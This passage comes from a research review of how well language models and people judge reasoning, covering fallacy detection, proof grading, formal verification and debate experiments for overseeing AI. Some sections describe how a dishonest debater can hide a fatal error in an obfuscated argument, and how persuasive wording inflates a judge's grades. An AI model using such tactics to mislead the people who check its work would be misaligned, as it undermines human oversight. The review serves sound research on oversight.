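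Three student volunteers checked a sample of 72 matched arguments, including 16 from a second collection of Reddit comments, and at least two of the three judged 67 valid. The classifier flagged 30 of the 53 CoCoLoFa arguments that passed this check (56.6%), so bad test items do not explain the high rate. The volunteers could not check facts, such as whether the climatologist in an argument existed or had been quoted correctly, so they confirmed only that the arguments were sound if their facts were true. Another panel judged only 77.5% of 40 sampled controls valid, so some of the flags on the controls were probably correct.

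The team also found 13 matched arguments that people had written in ordinary discussions. The classifier flagged seven of them (54%), compared with 19% of arguments on unrelated schemes. Thirteen arguments are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the result suggests that the problem also occurs in text written by people.

### Language models as fallacy detectors

The problem was milder in large language models. Singh and colleagues asked three of them to label each argument with one of the eight fallacy types or "none", without letting them reason first. They then repeated the test, asking only whether the argument commits a logical fallacy.

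| Detector | "None" class flagged | Matched arguments flagged | Difference when asked yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 16.6% | 58.9% | not applicable |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | −33.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | −7.7 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | −25.6 points |

When given the list of fallacies, the two Claude models flagged the matched arguments about 13 points more often than the "none" class, while Qwen flagged both about equally. When asked the yes-or-no question, all three models flagged the matched arguments less often than the "none" class. Choosing from a list may have pushed the models towards the fallacy whose scheme they recognised. The real comments may also have contained faults that the list didn't cover, in which case some of the supposed false positives were correct.

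The difference between the matched arguments and the controls was more stable. All three models gave the original fallacy's label to the matched arguments more often than to the controls, by 45.6 points for Haiku, 31.0 for Sonnet and 25.5 for Qwen. Scheme recognition therefore influences which fallacy a language model names, but it doesn't always make the model more likely to call sound arguments fallacious. The practical lesson for an overseer is to ask whether an argument is sound before asking which fallacy it commits, and to test the exact question on both sound and bad arguments.

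### Missing steps

An argument can also be faulty because it leaves something out. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, compared such omissions with errors that are visible in the text. They had a model write step-by-step reasoning leading to a verdict on each of 400 moral scenarios, presented as an image and a short description. Two annotators confirmed that the original reasoning was free of the errors under study. The team then removed an important step, made one step contradict another, or inserted a detail that was not in the image or description.

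Each of 800 people read one chain of reasoning and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. They reported an error in 69% of the chains with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They reported an error in 15.5% of the flawless chains.

Whether people reported errors depended partly on the verdict. When the final judgement matched the scenario's official label, they reported errors in 4% of flawless chains and 31% of those with a missing step. When it did not match, they reported errors in 27% and 48%. People apparently treated a conclusion they disliked as evidence of bad reasoning. This habit helps them catch some errors, but it does little to help them notice flaws in an argument whose conclusion they already accept.

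Confident wording also made people less likely to report an error. They reported one 47.0% of the time with neutral wording and 40.5% of the time with words such as "definitely" and "obvious", while their trust in the system stayed the same. These percentages seem to include the flawless chains, because their average is close to the average for all four types of chain and well below the average for the three flawed types. Part of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms.

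Six models that could read the images had the same difficulty detecting omitted steps. They detected 30% to 68% of the omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions and 50% to 88% of the invented details. In a smaller test with five attempts per chain, a judge found the contradictions every time but the omissions in only 28.4% of attempts. It missed 58% of the omissions in all five attempts, so repeating the question would not have helped with those.

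Changing the instructions helped a great deal, as Park and colleagues showed by giving a judge three versions.

| Instructions to the judge | Flawless chains flagged | Omissions detected | Contradictions detected | Invented details detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a factual or logical error | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Use definitions of the three error types | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Also check for a missing premise | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

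Defining the errors for the judge raised its detection rate for omissions by 48 percentage points without causing more false alarms. Also telling it to look specifically for missing premises added another 11 points but made it flag half of the flawless chains. Suppose 100 of 1,000 chains have a missing step and the other 900 are flawless. With the definitions alone, the judge would find 79 omissions and raise 180 false alarms. Adding the instruction would increase those numbers to 90 and 450, so an overseer would have to read 281 more chains to find 11 more omissions.

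Park and colleagues also report that omissions are the most common error in reasoning that models write without interference. The evidence for this is weaker, because many of the errors the judge reported could be false alarms. When its instructions included the definitions, the judge flagged errors in 23% of a sample of GPT-5.2's chains, hardly more than the 20% of flawless chains it wrongly flagged with the same instructions.

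*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, October 2026) found even lower detection rates on mathematical word problems. Four small open-weight judges read worked solutions and said whether the answer followed. They accepted between 78% and 99% of the solutions from which the experimenter had deleted a calculation. Qwen2.5 3B gave almost the same verdict every time, answering "valid" for 148 of 150 items. The largest judge, with 26 billion parameters, flagged 29.3% of solutions with an invented fact but only 4.7% of those with a deleted calculation.

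These figures show that the judges are insensitive to missing steps, not that they accept invalid reasoning. If a solution moves from "three boxes of four pens" to "12 pens", a reader can supply the multiplication, and Madiraju asked only whether the answer followed. Informal arguments also leave out premises that readers can supply. Some of Park and colleagues' participants may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to mention. A fair test of omissions needs to separate missing steps that any reader can fill in from those that hide a doubtful premise, which neither study does.

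### Models argued out of correct answers

Another way to test whether reasoning affects a model is to give it a bad argument against something it knows. *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this with LoFa, a benchmark of 1,952 factual questions and 19,492 arguments for wrong answers. The arguments cover ten types of fallacy.

The experimenters first ask the model a question, such as which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust. If the model answers correctly (oxygen), they state a false answer (silicon) without any argument. A model that accepts the false answer at this point is not tested further on that question. Otherwise, it receives up to three fallacious arguments for the false answer and answers the question again after each one. The main score, LFR@3, is the share of the remaining questions on which the model has not switched to a wrong answer after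 three arguments. Expressing uncertainty does not count as switching.

DeepSeek-V3 resisted fallacies in about 89% of cases, GPT-4 in 84% and the largest Llama 3.1 model in 77%. Within the Llama family, average resistance rose with size, from about 60% for the smallest model to 70% and then 77%. This pattern did not hold for equivocation, against which the three models scored 26%, 20% and 29%. GPT-4 was weakest against appeals to authority, which it resisted only 39% of the time on one of the four sets of questions. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 points on that set but did not help with appeals to authority.

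LoFa can't show how much of this effect comes from fallacious reasoning. The model that wrote the arguments used invented facts as well as true ones, so a model that was persuaded may have accepted a false premise rather than a bad inference. Comparing these arguments with ones that use the same invented facts without the fallacy would help separate the two. The models tested are also old now, and they were answering questions, not grading arguments. The results still matter for judges that check an argument against their own knowledge, because reading the argument can change the answer they would have given.

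Persuasive wording can also raise the score of a flawed solution without changing its mathematics. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that all 14 judges were susceptible and that average scores rose by up to 8%.

### From short edits to long reasoning

Most of these experiments used short texts with one deliberate flaw, which makes the results easier to interpret. But real reasoning often contains several flaws at once, and experimenters can insert only the kinds they have thought of. A judge that detects every inserted contradiction may still miss a subtler error that the test left out.

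Scientific claims are also an imperfect substitute for arguments. A claim that goes beyond its evidence is a conclusion without sufficient support, so Chen and colleagues tested that part of cogency closely, but not whether judges notice a premise that is irrelevant or that nobody should accept. Their edits were also unusually easy to classify. In the dispute about closing the city centre, people could disagree about whether adding a premise on trade strengthens the argument, so experimenters would not know whether the score should change.

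Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, applied the method to nearly 150 full papers on artificial intelligence and language processing. They had a language model identify each paper's results, the conclusions drawn from them and the overall finding. The model then broke one of the links between them. For example, it changed a finding that a system outperformed certain earlier methods into a claim that it outperformed all existing models. In others, it added an improvement that the experiments had not shown, or weakened a result while leaving the conclusion intact. It made matching changes throughout the text so the papers still read naturally. Neutral edits changed the spelling, grammar or layout, or switched sentences between active and passive.

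Automatic reviewers then wrote reports on the original and edited papers. The researchers compared how often the reports discussed soundness, how positive their comments were and what overall scores they gave. A reviewer that detected the broken logic should have written more critical reports on average, even if it did not identify the exact edit. But the flawed logic had no significant effect on the reviews.

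The result suggests that low sensitivity extends beyond judging isolated sentences. Length may make the problem worse, because the judge has to connect a claim in the abstract with a number many pages later. But a non-significant difference does not prove that the reviewers noticed nothing, since ordinary variation between reviews could hide a small effect. Some of the edits would be hard for anyone to catch. A score changed from 0.907 to 0.807 looks wrong only if something else in the paper depends on the original value. The reviewers were also writing general reports that covered novelty and presentation as well as logic. A judge told to trace each conclusion back to its results might do better, just as judges found more missing steps when their instructions defined the errors.

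## Grading proofs and reasoning steps whose correctness can be checked

Dycke and Gurevych planted errors in research papers because nobody had a complete list of the errors already there. In mathematics, logic and programming, experts or software can find the mistakes that models make on their own, so researchers can count how many a judge misses.

Checking final answers is not enough to grade reasoning, because a model can reach the right answer through wrong steps. Suppose a model solves 3x − (x − 4) = 10. It removes the brackets and writes 3x − x − 4 = 10, when the −4 should have become +4. It then moves the −4 to the other side without changing its sign, which gives 2x = 10 − 4 = 6 and x = 3. This is the right answer, but only because the two sign errors cancel. Given 3x + (x − 4) = 12, the same model would make only the second error and answer 2 instead of 4.

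*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) measured how often right answers come with invalid proofs in competition mathematics. Models solved recent contest problems with definite answers from MathArena, and experts checked the reasoning behind the correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 reached the right answer about equally often, but requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, to 59.5%. Roughly a third of o3's right answers therefore came with an invalid proof, and training that rewards only final answers would reinforce those proofs too.

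### Accepting and rejecting whole proofs

The full corpus contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 problems, mostly from high-school competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Thirteen experts, all former Olympiad contestants or finalists in their national selection, labelled each proof correct or incorrect and found 43% correct. Two experts graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If that tenth had the same share of correct proofs as the rest, kappa was about 0.80, compared with 0.12 for the crowd workers who rated IBM's everyday arguments.

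Graders can agree less on harder material. In *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026), three experienced graders marked models' answers to 11 graduate-level graph theory problems, and kappa between pairs of graders ranged from 0.48 to 0.83. Still, experts disagree much less about whether a proof is valid than ordinary raters do about whether an argument is good.

Dekoninck and colleagues used the agreement rate to estimate how often a single expert was wrong. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if they err independently at the same rate $p$,

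$$0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2$$

which gives a $p$ of about 5%. Most disagreements arose because one expert had overlooked an error. An error that both overlooked would count as agreement, so the true rate may be higher.

The team then tested automatic judges on 292 of the proofs, of which 36% were correct. GPT-5 gave the same verdict as the experts on 89.3% of them, or 90.8% with a majority vote over five attempts. The team concluded that the best models judge such proofs about as well as people do. GPT-4.1 matched the experts on only 61.4%, less than the 64% it would have scored by rejecting every proof.

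Four models judged their own and one another's proofs, and three of them were least accurate on their own. For example, o3 correctly judged 76.9% of its own proofs and about 85% to 88% of the other models' proofs. A developer who uses the same model to write and check proofs is therefore likely to get less accurate checks than that model would give on other models' proofs.

An accuracy of 89% could result from very different mixtures of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected proofs. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) counted the two kinds of error separately, using more advanced mathematics. Five models tried to prove 272 results from ten university subjects, and 48 experts with doctoral-level training spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.9 counted as a pass, which allowed minor gaps in the exposition but not in the logic. Seven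 automatic judges graded the same proofs.

| Grader | All proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

(The last two figures in the right-hand column follow from the other columns and the experts' pass rate.)

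DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was closest to the experts', but only because its errors partly cancelled. It passed nearly 40% of the flawed proofs and failed some of the sound ones. GPT-5.2 Pro matched the experts' scores most closely across the widest range of subjects. Yet in a batch of 1,000 proofs, it would accept about 618 sound ones and 123 flawed ones, so about a sixth of the proofs it accepted would be wrong. Many of these were probably near misses. Experts gave a lot of proofs a 0.75, for a sound structure with a subtle but fatal gap, and a judge that scores slightly too high will pass such a proof.

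The judges' leniency also varied by subject. In combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, Llama scored proofs 0.36 higher on average than the experts did, and Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that judges reward combinatorial proofs for looking rigorous and penalise proofs in complex analysis for leaving out routine steps that specialists take for granted.

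Another possible explanation for the inflated scores in combinatorics is that the models wrote more flawed proofs there. All of Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs about differential equations passed, but only 27.3% of its combinatorics proofs did. A judge that accepts the same share of flawed proofs in every subject will inflate the average most where flawed proofs are most common. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing the share of flawed proofs that each judge accepted in each subject.

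Stricter instructions made little difference. When GPT-5.2 Pro was told to penalise advanced theorems used without derivation, its correlation with the experts went from 0.69 to 0.67. Gonzalez and colleagues take this as evidence that better prompts cannot fix the problem. But the experts had not graded by the stricter standard, so a judge that followed it should have moved away from their scores. The result shows that the new rules barely affected the judge, and other instructions might still bring it closer to the experts.

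### Partial credit and reference solutions

Much of the reasoning that judges grade is only partly correct. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) tested in *RefGrader* whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could award partial credit on the Olympiad's scale from 0 to 7. The model was good at separating complete solutions from incomplete ones but hardly ever gave less than a 3, even to attempts that made no progress. On solutions from MathArena, its grades were off by 2.32 points on average, whereas giving every solution the mean grade would have been off by only 1.87.

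The team then gave the judge solutions that people had posted on a mathematics forum. The judge grouped them by approach, picked the group most like the attempt it was grading, broke that approach into steps, and divided the seven points among the steps before grading the attempt. The table shows how this affected its agreement with human graders, measured by a kappa that penalises larger disagreements more.

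| What the judge had | MathArena | Olympiad shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and attempt | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Also a similar reference solution | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Also a rubric based on that solution | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Best version of the rubric | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Most of the improvement came from the rubric. Averaging repeated grades from the original judge gave no consistent benefit, so the extra computation alone does not explain the improvement.

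In the Open Proof Corpus, by contrast, reference solutions had little effect. GPT-5's accuracy went from 89.3% to 89.0%, and no judge improved significantly. The tasks were different, though. A judge can often reject a proof by finding one gap, but to assign partial credit to an incomplete attempt, it also has to know what remains to be done, which a reference solution shows. Reference solutions are available for old Olympiad problems but not for unsolved research questions.

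A reference solution can also make a judge too rigid. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared a grader built on OpenAI's o3-mini with teaching assistants on a university course. Each of 30 students had submitted a long proof in five dependent parts. When grading solution quality, graduate and undergraduate assistants chose the same rubric item 86.67% of the time. The model agreed with the graduate assistants 67.33% of the time and with the undergraduates 62.67%. On the last part, the two groups of assistants agreed on 93.33% of submissions, but the model agreed with either group on only a third.

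The model often found real mistakes but treated them as more serious than the assistants did. It also marked students down for omitting steps the course allowed them to omit, and sometimes for taking a different route from the instructor's solution. This judge was too harsh, whereas most of the errors in the other studies came from judges being too lenient. One possible reason is that students write tersely and expect the reader to fill gaps, while models write proofs that look complete whether or not they are. The grader was also an older, smaller model, and a sample of 30 students on one course is too small to be conclusive.

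The assistants valued the model's comments more than its grades. When 13 other assistants ranked anonymous feedback on work that both groups had commented on, they ranked the model's feedback first in 28 of 81 cases, more often than any other option. An overseer might likewise use a judge to find possible errors and have a person decide how serious they are.

### Finding the step that went wrong

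A person who has to repair an argument needs to know where it first went wrong. The obvious method, checking each step against the ones before it and stopping at the first that does not follow, can identify a later step instead. Suppose a model plans deliveries for a 30-day month and assumes in step 2 that the month has four Saturdays, when it has five. Steps 3 to 5 follow from that assumption. Step 6 gives the date of the last Saturday as the 23rd, which is wrong because the 30th is also a Saturday. A judge that accepted step 2 as plausible will reject step 6, although the mistake is in step 2.

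Wang, Yang and colleagues (September 2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, propose that a judge check whether the problem and the earlier steps support each step $b_i$ ($I_i = 1$ if so) and whether $b_i$ is a valid basis for the next step ($O_i = 1$ if so). If a step is supported but is not a valid basis for the next one ($I_i = 1$ and $O_i = 0$), the judge splits the reasoning around it into smaller pieces and checks again. If the inconsistency remains, the judge compares several candidate steps and picks the one that best explains the failure.

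Wang and colleagues prove that a judge using only the answers to the first question will sometimes detect a problem later than one using both. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since two reasoning traces can have identical values of $I$ and differ in $O$. The second question also covers only the next step. In the delivery plan, step 3 follows from step 2, so step 2 would pass both tests, and the judge would have to trace the error back in the final comparison. The paper reports better results than existing methods on open-ended, medical and structured problems.

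After scoring the steps, a judge has to combine the scores, usually by averaging them or taking the lowest. Averaging can hide a fatal error, since nine steps that score 1 and a fatal one that scores 0 still average 0.9. Taking the lowest score avoids this, but then a single wrongly low score can fail a sound proof. A judge that wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps would pass a sound 20-step proof only 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$).

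In *Beyond Output Correctness*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that existing methods for grading the reasoning behind computer code both miss errors and raise false alarms. Three methods designed for general reasoning produced 709 missed errors and 360 false alarms on 732 reasoning traces that experts had labelled correct or incorrect. One method had the judge write its own reference answer and compare the trace with it. When this step caused the judge to disagree with the experts, the judge had nearly always missed an error (97.3% of cases), because it and the trace could share a misconception. Judges missed other errors because they never looked up whether a claim about a software library was true.

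The team also measured how often a plain judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored a correct trace higher than an incorrect one. It did so 50% to 54% of the time on the four sets of traces, where guessing would give 50%. With web search and a penalty for overconfident answers to ambiguous tasks, the same model reached 64% to 72%. On repairs to real software projects, removing search lowered its result from 64% to 48%. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, so these results are poor estimates of what current judges can do, but a newer judge would still have to look up facts it doesn't know.

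On one of the four datasets, each method's results were identical whether the team compared its scores with the correctness of the reasoning or of the final code. The reasoning and code labels therefore seem to coincide. If they do, this dataset cannot show whether a judge notices bad reasoning behind good code.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

In software security, a correct verdict with a false explanation can do harm. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, October 2026) gives an example in which a program removes an entry from a temporary store, releases its memory, and then reads the entry's name from that memory to log it. Reading memory after releasing it is a serious vulnerability. A model correctly reported this type of vulnerability but placed it several lines too early, because an outdated comment in the code suggested that the removal had already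 released the memory. A programmer who trusted the explanation would fix the wrong line. The judge accepted the explanation because it was misled by the same comment.

The team wanted to check such explanations without relying on another model's judgment, so it had models fill in a structured record of each memory operation, the order of events and the final verdict. Software then compared most of the record with the code. It found flaws about as often in records with correct verdicts as in those with incorrect ones. For example, 39% of the records in each group misstated how the memory's state changed.

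That result may depend on how hard the task was. In a preliminary test on 64 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, GPT-5.6 Sol was right about whether a function was vulnerable only 59% of the time, and it identified the correct type of vulnerability in 13% of the vulnerable functions. When accuracy is this close to chance, many of the correct verdicts are lucky, and there is no reason to expect better reasoning behind those than behind the wrong ones. The link between good reasoning and right answers could be much stronger on tasks that models do well.

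Hu and colleagues also report that a judge reading ordinary prose explanations missed 86.8% of the cases in which their software found a flaw. But the prose and the structured record were separate outputs, so an error in the record, such as an omitted variable, may not have appeared in the prose. In a fairer comparison, the team inserted errors into the structured records and gave the same records to the software and to judges. The software and Mistral Large caught every wrongly ordered change of state, while GPT-4.1 caught between none and half, depending on the type of vulnerability. None of the judges was a current frontier model.

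### Proofs that a computer can check

For some reasoning, software can replace the judge. In formal verification, someone writes a claim and its proof in a language with exact rules, and a program checks that every step obeys them. Mathematicians most often use a language called Lean. Its checker accepts or rejects a proof by these rules alone, so length and confident wording don't affect the result. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, from Understanding AI, reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any referee could read. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November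 2026).

The checker confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. Suppose a bank wants proof that its software never lets a balance fall below zero, and a programmer represents balances in Lean as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Lean defines subtraction on those numbers so that 3 − 5 is 0. The proof is then trivial, whatever the software does, because a natural number can't be negative. Many experts can inspect the formal statement of a famous conjecture, which is short and uses definitions they already know. But a new claim about a complicated system may need pages of definitions, and a mistake in any of them could make the proof worthless.

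Translation is also the weak point when researchers apply this approach to ordinary language. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model translate premises and reasoning steps into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about "all" and "some". A theorem prover, which is a program that searches for proofs, then tests each step by adding its negation to the premises and looking for a contradiction. If there is one, the step follows from the premises. The prover also looks for a set of valid steps that together establish the conclusion, which exposes reasoning that reaches the right answer without supporting it.

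On 10,830 pieces of reasoning about logic puzzles and similar problems, the method was over 42 points better at classifying steps than judges working from prompts alone. Most of its failures came from translation errors. Translation was more than 99% accurate for simply worded problems but less accurate for more natural language. The system also used an answer key, which an overseer would lack. If the prover's verdict on the conclusion contradicted the key, the system discarded the translation and tried again. Without a key, a bad translation could pass unnoticed.

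A prover could not settle most everyday arguments even if they were translated perfectly into first-order logic. It checks whether a conclusion must follow from the premises, and in defeasible arguments, like the one for taking an umbrella, the premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. The argument would pass if someone added the premise "if heavy rain is forecast, take an umbrella", but the reader wanted to know whether to accept that premise.

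### Quality beyond correctness

Mathematicians also want proofs that they can follow and learn from. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) compared 13 recent models on five such qualities: conciseness, freedom from heavy calculation, simplicity of ideas, variety of approach, and the ability to use a requested technique. To measure conciseness, they had a model shorten each proof as far as possible without changing its logic, then divided the original length by the new one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as the shortened versions.

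A model's accuracy correlated strongly only with its ability to use a requested technique (rank correlation 0.89). This is expected, since an attempt counted as a success only if the solution was correct. Correlations for the other four qualities were between 0.2 and 0.4. Clear writing can also conflict with correctness. When the team asked firmly for shorter proofs, the typical model's accuracy dropped by 10.9 percentage points, as models began to skip essential steps or assert them without proof.

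Petrov and colleagues' main comparison used only proofs that reached the known answer and that a judge considered complete. They could measure four qualities without this filter. When they dropped it, the five most accurate models' ratings fell in 18 of 20 cases, while the other eight models' ratings rose in 26 of 32. GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 93.4% of the problems, was rated lower on all four qualities. The weaker models' wrong proofs were often short, high-level and easy to follow because they left out the difficult part.

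This is a serious problem for grading contested arguments, because nobody can remove the wrong ones before grading. A policy paper that ignores the main objection will usually be shorter and clearer than one that addresses it. A judge asked for an overall grade may then reward the omission, and the overseer will have no answer key to catch the mistake with.

### Arguments without an answer key

We can probably learn more about how well a judge will assess contested arguments from its failures on proofs than from its successes. Proofs should be easier to judge in several ways, because the premises are stated, experts largely agree on the standard, and one invalid step is enough to reject the whole proof. If GPT-5.2 Pro still accepts 38% of flawed proofs, an overseer needs positive evidence before trusting it to find flaws in an argument for a new tax. University mathematics may be harder than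 most policy arguments, and some flaws in policy arguments are obvious to any careful reader. But others depend on specialist facts or on considerations the text never mentions.

Success at grading proofs is harder to extend to disputed questions. GPT-5 could match experts on Olympiad proofs because those experts mostly agreed with each other. Reasonable people weigh clean air and trade differently when they argue about closing a city centre to cars, so a judge that applied one standard perfectly would still disagree with some of them. The rubrics that improved partial-credit grading also came from known solutions, and a disputed question has no solution that all sides accept.

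Parts of a contested argument can still be checked. In the argument about the city centre, a judge with access to the engineer's study could confirm that the air became cleaner in ten of the twelve cities, recalculate the averages, and check whether similar cities without a closure improved as much. Researchers can measure how often a judge gets such checks right. They need to assess it separately on the remaining steps, such as deciding how much lost trade the cleaner air is worth, because accuracy on the arithmetic is no evidence that it handles those steps well.

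## Debate experiments with human and AI judges

An overseer who can't find the flaw in an argument could ask another model to look for it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a contest in which two models take turns making short statements about a question, and a person then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. They meant debate as a way to train models on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. It can only work if a weaker judge gets the answer right more often after hearing stronger models argue, and researchers can test that without training anything.

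The argument for debate is that lying should be harder than refuting a lie, because a model defending a false answer has to make every step look right, while its opponent only has to expose one bad step. Suppose one model defends closing a city centre to cars by citing the engineer's ten successes out of twelve. Its opponent might reply that the air improved just as much in similar cities that stayed open to cars. A judge who would not have thought to ask about those cities now has a specific claim to check.

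Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. If debate is useful because of the opponent, judges should be more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. They should also be more accurate than when they answer alone, since otherwise the arguments don't help them.

### Errors that nobody can locate

Debate loses its advantage when neither the judge nor the opposing debater can find the error. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests with human debaters and judges in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find. They called this an obfuscated argument and had no fix for it.

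The problem arises because long reasoning has to be split up. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a calculation that is short for an AI system may be far too long to write out in steps that a person can judge. The debaters therefore divide the main claim into subclaims, choose one to dispute, and repeat this until they reach a question that a person can answer, so the judge sees only one path through the argument.

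Suppose each claim is split into ten smaller ones and the debaters go down three levels, so the argument has 1,000 small steps, one of them false. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which step is false. If it has to guess at each level, it will lead the judge to the false step once in 1,000 debates. In the other 999, the judge will find a sound step and may accept a false conclusion. A judge who distrusts all such arguments will also reject the sound ones, because a path through a sound argument looks the same as a path that misses the false step.

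*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a partial solution. A prover model breaks the claim into subclaims, an estimator model estimates the probability that each is true, and the prover then chooses an estimate to dispute. The estimator can spread its doubt over all the subclaims, so it doesn't have to find the error. If it gives each of 1,000 independent subclaims a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%.

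Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can always win if it can break the problem, in a stable way, into subproblems it can solve. Stable means roughly that small changes in the estimates do not overturn the conclusion. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, with a similar amount of computation, even if the prover's argument is obfuscated and unstable.

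The requirement of stability rules out some good arguments. In the example with 1,000 steps, changing the estimated probability that each step is right from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the chance that the whole argument is right from 37% to 90%, so the verdict depends on differences that nobody could estimate reliably. An argument from ten independent studies, any six of which would be enough, is much more stable. For some true claims, the only arguments a model can find efficiently may be unstable, and the protocol rejects these claims because it can't distinguish them from false ones. Rejecting a true claim is safer for an overseer than accepting a false one, but the requirement could exclude much of the long technical reasoning that people most need help with.

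The proofs also don't establish how well people judge. Zhang and colleagues point out that formal analyses of debate usually use an efficient algorithm as the verifier, which consults a person only a few times. In their approach a person is the verifier, so they add an allowance for how often that person gets a check wrong. Experiments have to determine the size of that allowance, but most so far have used much simpler forms of debate.

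### Debaters who know more than the judge

Early results depended on who could see the evidence. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let debaters read a story that the judge could not see, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Consultants caused many of the errors in consultancy by obscuring the relevant evidence.

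Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same arrangement with language models as debaters. The models could read a science-fiction story and argued about a comprehension question, while the judge saw only their arguments. Debate helped both human and AI judges, and it helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. Human judges were more accurate than AI judges under every protocol.

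These debaters could help a judge just by supplying passages from the story, which is different from helping the judge reason about evidence that everyone has. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, and also had judges answer without help. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than answering alone. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

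Some of debate's advantage over consultancy also came from how researchers set up the comparison. They usually assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right only 50% of the time. A consultant that can choose its answer will usually defend the one it thinks is right, so believing it may be a good strategy. Later experiments therefore often use "open" consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own answer.

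### People and models with different starting points

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether debate can correct a judge who starts with a false belief. They analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models. The team wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten little-known scientific and technological subjects. One pair concerns US policy towards supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, and anyone who thinks such aircraft never existed is likely to choose the false statement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three turns of at most 100 words each. The judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

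| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant, but the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not (p = .068). Consultancy made people more confident but did not improve their accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

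The gain for people was probably smaller than it looks. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so its accuracy would have risen by nearly nine points if people had ignored the arguments and guessed. The final 57.6% is 53 right answers out of 92, and guessing would produce a result at least that far from 50% about one time in six.

Better evidence comes from two other groups, who read a debate before discussing it with other people or with AI models. Their accuracy after reading rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, though neither rise was significant on its own. Across all three groups combined, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, so debate probably helped. Its advantage over consultancy is less certain, because the original debate group finished nine percentage points ahead of the consultancy group, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

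People's confidence after a debate also helped indicate whether their answers were right. In the pooled results from the debate and human discussion groups, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. An overseer could accept these confident answers and send the rest for further checking, but they made up only 27.6% of the total, so most answers would still need checking.

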